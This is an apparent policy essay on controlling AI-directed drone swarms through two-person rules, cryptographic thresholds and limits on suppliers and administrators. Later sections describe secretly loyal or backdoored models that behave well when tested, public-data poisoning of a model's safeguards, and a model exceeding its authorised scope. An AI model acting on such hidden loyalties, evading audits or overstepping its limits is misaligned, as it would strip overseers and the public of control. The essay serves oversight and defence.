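The rule also requires more staff. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* reports that the Air Force cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third in the mid-1970s. It shortened shifts from 36 hours to 24 and let one officer sleep inside the centre. Crews still take turns to rest, and the U.S. Department of Defense says at least one officer is always awake. An alarm can wake the other in time to turn a key, but a sleeping officer can't keep watch on a colleague. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports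 that the Air Force punished two crews in 2013 for leaving the blast door open while one officer slept. The safety rules require both officers to be awake when the door is open. A swarm operator may give orders all night, so a second officer who had to approve them would need to stay awake too.

### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it but needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If that account is right, a consent rule may have prevented a nuclear war.

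The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures above 45°C and men fainting one after another. Savitsky couldn't reach Moscow, shouted that war might already have started, and ordered the torpedo made ready. Then he consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't mention a rule that required their consent. Peace News states there was one, but cites no document.

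Other evidence about the rules is inconsistent. On another submarine in the same brigade, the officer responsible for the torpedo's security warned the captain that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters, according to the National Security Archive. But The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis* says the crews had no specific instructions on whether or when they could use the weapon.

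The witnesses also differ about when the danger was greatest. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, placed it after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, American aircraft were flying low over the submarine with searchlights and firing their guns close by. Savitsky thought the war had begun and called for a dive and for the torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. In Ketov's version, the order never reached the torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko. But Leonenko remembered Savitsky getting down to the control room and giving it, according to Peace News, which draws on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy.

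None of these three men heard what Savitsky and Arkhipov said to each other on the tower. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov avoids the question of the nuclear torpedo and leaves out his own part. He was also the brigade's chief of staff, which gave Savitsky reason to listen to him whether or not a rule required it, and he was not aboard any of the other three submarines.

B-59 is therefore weak evidence that consent rules work, and somewhat better evidence for having a colleague who can see something the commander has missed. The two men had been through the same heat and the same silence from Moscow, but if Ketov is right, Arkhipov could calm the captain because he had seen a signal lamp that the captain had not.

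### The arithmetic of a second person

Suppose each operator has a 0.001 probability of being compromised on any given night. If an order needs two operators, and their failures are independent, the probability that both are compromised is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001.

In practice something may connect them, such as one kidnapper, one forged message or one political cause. This is common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards thought to be independent. Let p be the probability that one operator is compromised, and β the share of compromises with a cause that reaches both. Then:

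P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is less than 0.000001. The total is about 0.00005, roughly 50 times higher than if the operators were independent. A force with 100 such pairs on duty every night would have nearly two cases a year in which both operators in a pair were compromised, rather than one every 27 years.

Requiring a third person to agree hardly helps if the same cause affects all three, because the 0.00005 remains. Reducing β from 5% to 1% would lower the total to about 0.00001. A force that already requires two people to agree should therefore make them more independent before it adds a third.

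The value of 0.001 for p is an assumption, and it may be too low. If p were 3%, roughly the removal rate that Abrams gives for 1990, two independent operators would both be compromised with probability 0.0009. If 5% of compromises had shared causes, this would rise to 0.0023, less than three times as high. Shared causes matter most in a well-vetted force, because two operators there are very unlikely to be compromised independently.

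As in the always/never example, requiring a second person also makes proper orders less reliable, because two officers who are each present 95% of the time are both present only 90.25% of the time. Appointing three officers and requiring any two to agree solves this. All three are present 85.7% of the time and exactly two are present 13.5% of the time, so at least two are present 99.3% of the time.

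| Who must agree | Enough people present | Enough compromised, if independent | Enough compromised, with 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 95% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two of two | 90.25% | 0.000001 | 0.000051 |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.000003 | 0.000053 |
| Three of three | 85.7% | 0.000000001 | 0.00005 |

Accepting orders from any two of three officers lets proper orders through more often than relying on a single operator, and makes misuse about 19 times less likely even with shared causes. The force must train, vet and keep awake two extra people. The gain in availability assumes that absences are unrelated. If all three officers depend on one radio link that fails 2% of the time, availability falls from 99.3% to 97.3%.

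### Threshold cryptography

Vehicles need a way to check that two of the three officers agreed. Threshold cryptography provides one by splitting a secret key among the officers so that any two can use it together but none can use it alone.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret among several people. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The system picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 3x + 7, and gives each officer one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two officers can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. An officer with only one point can draw lines through it that cross the axis anywhere, so the point alone does not reveal the secret. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which ensures that one point doesn't rule out any possible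 secret.

With this method, the computer that combines the two points ends up holding the whole key, so whoever controls that computer could give orders alone. Threshold signatures avoid this problem because nobody assembles the key. Each officer's device uses its share to produce part of a digital signature, and two parts combine into a complete one. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for one such scheme, FROST, in 2024. A vehicle checks the result like any other signature and can't tell which two officers signed, so the force needs a separate record of who did.

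Two officers could sign a swarm's permit before launch, so that each vehicle could independently check that both had agreed to the terms.

The mathematics only ensures that enough shares of the key were used, though, and one person may end up with two of them. If an officer lends a colleague a card and PIN, the colleague can sign for both of them. Whoever divided the key could also have kept a copy, unless the officers' devices generated their shares together. A signature also doesn't show that the officers understood what they signed.

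### Conspiracy, coercion and inattention

In the Northern Bank robbery of 2004, a gang defeated a two-person rule by taking both managers' families hostage. Bunn and Sagan add that the thieves reached the managers' homes disguised as policemen, and that a study of major crimes found that such coercion often succeeds. The thieves had to control two households, but they knew in advance which two. A military force could make such coercion harder by choosing the second officer at random when an order needs approval. With twelve possible approvers, a gang that had coerced the operator and one approver would have a 1 in 12 chance that the order went to that approver.

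Requiring a second person's approval gives no protection if the first person can recruit them. Two of Indira Gandhi's guards killed her in 1984, after officials had responded to death threats by adding security staff at her home. The officer in charge said afterwards that they had reorganised security to stop an attack from outside. One of the killers was a long-standing bodyguard and the other was new, but the assault on the Golden Temple had given both men the same grievance, so their loyalty did not fail independently. Neither needed the other's permission to shoot, so the case is more about conspiracy than joint approval. A force should draw its two officers from different units, with different superiors and different friends. Excluding a whole community would punish many loyal people and leave the remaining officers more alike.

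Conspiracies are common enough to plan for. They made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, and in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a threat from several insiders as highly credible. The 10% is not an estimate of β, because it is a share of crimes, and thieves at a well-guarded site may need a partner. Still, given that figure, 5% does not seem especially pessimistic.

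A joint safeguard can also fail when everyone involved is honest. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warns that hiring more guards can make nuclear sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises the reasons: one event can disable several safeguards together, people check less carefully when they know that others are checking, and people take more risks when they feel protected. Norman suggests NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of careless checking. It crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft.

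Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. An operator who has to wait for a second signature during an attack would have a strong reason to learn a colleague's PIN.

In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) explains that the second pilot was supposed to confirm the helicopters' identity independently. He couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

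Nobody has measured the strength of this effect well. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that six guards would then achieve nothing. He finds it more plausible that each new guard leaves the others 85% as effective as before. If the guards' chances of success combine independently, six guards would then be about 91% effective. Bunn says no public data can settle which assumption is right, and proposes collecting some from exercises. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them, shared failures and careless checking, but these results depend on the assumptions built into the simulation.

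Even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption, two guards are more effective than one (84% versus 75%). Effectiveness starts to fall with the third. This is a good argument against long chains of approval, where each officer relies on the next, but not against having a second person.

### Two people looking at one display

Two officers who approve an order are much less independent than they seem if both rely on the same AI-generated display. If the software labels an ambulance as a van, both see a van. If half of all compromises reached both officers through a shared display, the probability that both fail would be about 0.0005, so adding the second officer would only halve the risk.

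Requiring several people to sign did not stop thieves from stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers viewed transactions, so the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer while their devices signed a different one. Extra signers looking at the same page would probably have approved it too.

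People can also share a mistaken expectation, and then even accurate data may not correct them. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* expected an Iranian attack and shot down an airliner with nearly 300 people on board. Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, notes that the crew's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but they misread it as descending towards them. Dumas recommends giving one member of a group the explicit task of finding weaknesses in the others' proposals. This task would suit a second officer, provided that the operator does not write that officer's evaluation.

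The second officer also needs a source of information other than the orchestrator's summary. This officer could hear the operator's original words, watch raw video from a few vehicles, and write down what the order should do before seeing the software's plan. Any difference between the plan and what the officer wrote would be a reason to stop and ask. These checks might take several minutes.

Hospitals show how easily such a procedure becomes a formality. In a 2020 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines to children in an Australian hospital whose policy required a second nurse to check many of the doses. Only about 1% of the required checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. The researchers found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors, although so few doses went unchecked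 that the comparison is weak.

A force could measure whether its second officers are paying attention. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage to test whether screeners notice. An instructor could likewise put false requests into the approval queue, such as an order that reaches two streets beyond the permitted area, and count how many the officers reject. The system would need to reliably stop false requests from reaching real vehicles.

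### An AI system as the second party

A force short of people may want an AI system to give the second approval. The system would not need sleep or lose concentration after forty orders in a night, and it has no family for anyone to threaten. It could also compare every order with the permit in a fraction of a second.

The main objection to having an AI system give the second approval is that if every unit used a copy of the same system, every copy would have the same flaws. An enemy who found wording that misled one copy could mislead them all. If the system were secretly loyal to a particular person or group, they would control the second approval for the whole force. A human second officer can fail just as badly, but a plotter would have to corrupt such officers one at a time.

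Using a model from a different company than the orchestrator's would help less than one might expect. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors. These were exam-style questions, not military orders, but the result is a reason not to treat two models as independent checks.

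It would be safer to let an AI system object to orders but not approve them. It could hold up an order that seemed to break the permit, and two people would still have to approve. Its false alarms would delay proper orders but not permanently block them. If it wrongly held up 1% of proper orders, an operator who gave 40 orders in a night would have about a one in three chance of at least one unnecessary delay. Two officers could clear each false alarm in a few minutes, but officers who do this every week may start to clear real alarms without reading them.

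### Each strike or the whole mission

Requiring two people to approve every order would remove most of the speed that makes a swarm attractive. If a second officer spent three minutes on each of 40 orders, approval would take two hours, compared with 12 minutes if only four of the orders needed a second approval.

Two people should have to approve any order that widens what the swarm may do, such as entering a new district, switching from watching to firing, releasing more munitions or extending the expiry time. A commander can usually anticipate these orders. The operator can be left to move vehicles between streets inside the permitted area and to launch interceptors at incoming drones. The stop officer should be able to halt the swarm alone, but restarting it should take two people, so that a malicious halt can delay an operation but not end it.

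The harder choice is whether a second person should approve each strike or approve a bounded mission once. Approving each strike lets someone look at the actual target at the time. But if 20 vehicles find targets within a minute and the approving officer spends 30 seconds on each, the last vehicle waits about ten minutes. Pressure to go faster can make the check cursory. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

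When the two officers approve a mission, they can spend half an hour reviewing the map, the purpose and the permit. Their approval covers the worst outcome the permit allows, so a mission with ten munitions needs much less caution than one with a hundred. But if they approve it at six in the evening, they can't know that an ambulance will leave the district at midnight.

Having a second person approve each strike protects better against mistaken identity. It works poorly against an operator who wants to surround a parliament, because each vehicle's movement may look ordinary by itself. Having the second person approve the mission gives them a chance to ask why the swarm is going to the parliament.

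For the search of the district, a force could combine them. Two officers would sign a permit to watch and block the roads, but not to fire. If the captain later wanted to fire on a vehicle, a second officer would review the raw video of it before agreeing. There should be few such requests in a night, and a van already stopped at a roadblock can wait for the review. A battle against an armoured column would produce far too many requests to review this way, so the two officers could instead approve a fixed number of munitions for one stretch of road, and the operator would have to return to them for more.

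## Suppliers and administrators who also hold control

Two officers may have to sign a swarm's permit, but an administrator creates their accounts and a company wrote the software that reads their orders. These people never sit at the command interface, yet they can change what the force does. In the search of the district, they could do so in several ways:

| Means of control | Who has it | Possible effect on the search |
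|---|---|---|
| Training the model | AI developer | The software treats ambulances as vehicles to stop |
| Updates | Supplier, or an intruder in its systems | "Stop" means something different from one night to the next |
| Permissions | Administrator | The boundary moves, or a stranger gets a captain's account |
| Network | Satellite or telephone company | Vehicles near the ring road lose contact |
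| Withdrawal of service | Supplier's management | The orchestrator stops working, or refuses some orders |

Software updates are dangerous because they come through a channel that everyone is supposed to trust. By 2019 Russian intelligence officers had broken into the software company SolarWinds, and in 2020 they hid a back door in an update that about 18,000 customers received. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, which showed who had issued it but not whether it was safe.

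### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's SpaceX, connected Ukrainian commanders, drones and artillery from the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion. In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, it stopped working along parts of the front.

The fullest account of what happened is a Reuters investigation published in July 2025 and carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Three people familiar with the order said that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff had deactivated at least a hundred terminals. They believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons, which some senior US officials also feared. SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. Musk did not respond, though he had written in March 2025, "We would never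 do such a thing."

The loss of service is well established, because people who used Starlink near the front described it and some news outlets reported it at the time. Musk was probably responsible, but this is less certain because the evidence comes from three unnamed people and the company disputes the story. Reuters could not establish the exact date, area or duration. A signals specialist remembered the outage lasting several hours, while a drone expert remembered several days.

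The effect on the fighting is also uncertain. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the outage had stopped troops from surrounding a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the outage seems to have delayed an operation without determining the outcome of the campaign.

People often confuse this incident with another one in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink switched off there to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

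Ukrainian soldiers could not tell whether they were facing a technical fault, sabotage or a decision by the supplier in California. Their officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and learned little. A swarm operator who lost a supplier's network would be just as uncertain, and the vehicles would do whatever someone had programmed them to do without a link. An accident can also cut the connection. In July 2025 an internal software problem took Starlink down for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it had failed "across the entire front".

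The Pentagon signed a contract in 2023 to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine, but Musk still restricts its use inside Russia. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that President Zelenskyy asked President Trump in July 2026 to help him get Musk's permission to use Starlink to guide strikes there. Trump did not commit to helping. The contract's terms are not public, so the restriction may suit Washington as well as Musk. SpaceX's control has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026, the company and the Ukrainian government began allowing only registered terminals to connect, which cut off many that Russian troops had been using.

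Starlink carried Ukraine's orders but did not interpret them. The case is good evidence that a supplier can cut off a force's communications, but it does not show a supplier changing what an order means. The company behind an orchestrator could change an order's meaning, for example by having the software ignore one kind of target, and this would be harder to notice than a loss of communications.

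### Edward Snowden and the NSA's administrators

An administrator needs wide access to keep a system running. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, copied secret documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. The Pentagon's inspector general put the number he took at about 1.5 million. Snowden says he wanted to expose illegal surveillance, and in 2020 an appeals court held that one program he had revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, broke the law. The security problem is the same whatever his motive, because a foreign spy with his access could have copied the same files.

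The NSA responded with 40 security measures, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The inspector general then examined seven that concerned administrators and other people with special access. The National Security Archive has published a redacted copy of the 2016 audit, which reached these conclusions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Levels of access that match administrators' tasks | Effective |
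| A count of administrators | Effective |
| Two people required for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place |
| Software to monitor people with special access | Not effective |
| Fewer people with special access | Not effective, and the number rose |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective, and the number rose |

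Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had special access. Its first count came from a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. It asked everyone who needed permission to use removable media to apply again, then compared the number of applications with an earlier guess and reported a reduction. Auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, which left the equipment exposed to anyone in the room.

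NSA officials replied that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no plan could remove every insider risk. They called their progress "a good news story". The auditors acknowledged improvements, according to Government Executive (2017). But Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reports that the agency's own inspector general found it had still not properly implemented two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) described the same weakness six years after the leak.

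The reforms also failed to stop Harold Martin, another NSA contractor. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, two days before the date on the audit. He had been taking secret material home for about twenty years.

The NSA mainly worried that administrators would copy files. A swarm's administrator could do more harm by changing them, for instance by widening a permit or deleting the record of an order. A second administrator should have to approve such changes, and the log should go to a computer that neither controls. The NSA's experience suggests that a force should count its administrators from the first day and test whether the controls work, instead of accepting a report that they are installed. The force will also need a way to make urgent repairs when only one administrator is awake, and someone should review every use the next day.

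### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. If the model that interprets orders had one, the swarm might serve that person or group at a critical moment, even if every operator were honest and every permit correct.

Forethought thinks the person most likely to insert a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, senior employee or foreign adversary might also do it. At present this would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Forethought expects it to become easier once AI systems do most AI research, because a chief executive could have them do the work. A loyal system could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build. A defence ministry that carefully inspected a finished orchestrator might therefore be doing so several model generations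 after the loyalty was first inserted.

Testing could miss a model's secret loyalty if the auditors have weaker AI tools than the company they are checking, or if they lack access to the training data and the model's inner workings. The model may also behave well whenever it detects a test.

Random testing can easily miss rare behaviour, even when the model isn't hiding it. Suppose a model misinterprets one order in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 random orders has less than a 10% chance of seeing this, and would need about 30,000 orders for a 95% chance. Ordinary orders will never reveal behaviour that appears only in a real constitutional crisis.

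Published experiments support part of this concern. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have trained publicly available models to have secret loyalties that auditors could not find by questioning them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes one such experiment, by Lamerton and Roger in 2026, in which the models favoured someone only under specific conditions. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took.

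These were narrow behaviours that researchers had planted. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a model that waits for months and judges for itself when to help its master. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in *AI Integrity* that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence for that, but might acquire them soon. They think it is already feasible to build a model that misbehaves when it sees a particular phrase.

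Auditors have had some success with better tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on, and found that success varied greatly with how the models had been trained. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a new method on seven of these models, and it worked on all of them. But the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to provoke it. The result is encouraging for detecting fairly obvious behaviours, but it is weak evidence that the method would find subtle ones.

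The closest case in a widely used product is Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. An orchestrator that consulted its maker's opinions about whom to stop would be dangerous even if nobody had designed it to do so.

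Auditors can guess whom a secret loyalty would serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority suspects, mainly senior officials and AI company leaders, or up to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training systems. An auditor could test an orchestrator for such a loyalty by giving it the same order many times, changing only who would benefit. This would work less well on a model that recognised the test.

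### Companies that limit what armed forces may do

Suppliers also use their control openly, by refusing work or by writing limits into contracts. Google was a successful entrant in the Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge, but told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was leaving. It did so after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

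SpaceX and xAI reportedly joined the contest. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* notes that Musk had earlier argued against using AI for lethal autonomy without meaningful human oversight. If the two companies won and the force also relied on Starlink, Musk would control both the software that interpreted the force's orders and the network that carried them.

The most serious dispute over permitted uses involved Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It said its models were not reliable enough for such weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War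 Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained protections on both subjects. Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were split.

Forethought sees contractual limits as a useful check because a government can't rewrite them alone. A president who wanted to use a swarm against the legislature would have to break the contract or find another supplier, and either might take time and attract attention. Engineers may also know about faults in a model that its buyers haven't found.

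The case against such limits is that nobody elected the company. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a government that misuses its army, and the executive may have investors or foreign factories to protect. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, complained that Starlink's structure allowed Musk's "whims to dictate access to vital infrastructure". A company could also be wrong about what is lawful, or withdraw a weapon that soldiers need to survive.

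The strength of both arguments depends on when the supplier acts. A company that refuses a contract, or states its limits before signing one, leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. A company that cuts off service during a battle leaves the government no time to find another supplier and can cause deaths on the government's side. A democracy can therefore reasonably accept limits agreed in advance while forbidding suppliers to add new ones during an operation.

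Contractual limits are still a weak defence against a coup. A government can pressure a supplier, as Anthropic's experience shows, and a rival may accept looser terms. If a legislature wrote the limits into law, they would apply to every supplier, and voters could remove the legislators who chose them.

### A model that exceeds its authority

An orchestrator can also exceed its orders without any plot by its supplier. For example, a developer might find in internal tests that a new general-purpose model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

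That fault might be only a nuisance in an office, but a model that interprets a captain's orders would need the ability that this one lacked. An orchestrator told to watch the ring road might send vehicles into the next district to watch it from a better position. Skill at planning routes would not prevent this. The developer's tests would not show how often a military system would exceed its limits, because office tasks differ so much from military orders.

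The developer might hold the model back, which is how testing should work, but it would have run the tests and made the decision by itself. An armed force should be able to run its own tests, and its contract should require the supplier to disclose such results. Permits that the vehicles themselves enforce would also help, provided the enforcing software is separate from the model.

### What governments can do about it

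Forethought recommends that governments use AI from several independent companies to develop military systems. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that one person is unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so models from different companies can check one another's work and reveal a secret loyalty that only one of them has. These checks are less reliable for catching ordinary mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

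The number of companies on a contract can be misleading, because a second supplier gives a force a replacement only if it supplies the same part as the first. The four companies in the winning entry described earlier each supply a different part, so each adds another way for the force to fail. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one failed would be almost 4%.

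Replacements for a supplier may not exist. In 2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites, while its nearest competitor in low orbit, OneWeb, had about 650. Poland uses several satellite systems despite the cost, and its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters that in wartime "you want duplicated systems". AI companies may also share a hidden weakness if they train on the same public data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher planted text in public code collections that later weakened the safeguards of a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. Such text could reach several companies at once. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also rates it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest, which would leave no equal to check it.

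Forethought wants independent auditors to see a model's inner workings, its training data, the code that trained it and the records of changes to that code. Companies will worry about their commercial secrets, so they might allow audits only on their own premises. An audit covers only the version examined, so a supplier that updates its model every month could make the result out of date within weeks. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that governments should get their testing tools from someone other than the company under test, because an attacker with enough access could tamper with the monitoring software too.

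**Keys held by the government.** Vehicles could be set to accept an update only if both the government and the supplier had signed it. The force could then try the update on a few vehicles and keep the previous version ready. If the orchestrator also ran on the government's own computers, the supplier could not switch it off remotely. These measures address unwanted updates and withdrawal of service, but they can't detect a loyalty already present in the model. Testing also delays urgent repairs, and if an enemy is already exploiting a fault, a week of tests may do more harm than a hasty update.

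Government keys would also remove the supplier as an obstacle to a leader who wanted to misuse the force. If the force could operate at home, several institutions could each hold a share of the key, so that the defence ministry could not approve an update alone. A parliament's technical office might hold one share if it had staff who could examine an update at any hour.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend insider-threat programmes at AI companies. Vetting developers could deter a foreign agent or an employee with gambling debts, though Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied classified files. Vetting is less promising for the people Forethought worries about most, because a company's security staff would have to investigate the executives who pay them, and a government might be reluctant to exclude the head of a company whose product it can't replace. It would be more practical to require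 that nobody, including the chief executive, can change a military model without a second person's approval and a record that outsiders can inspect.
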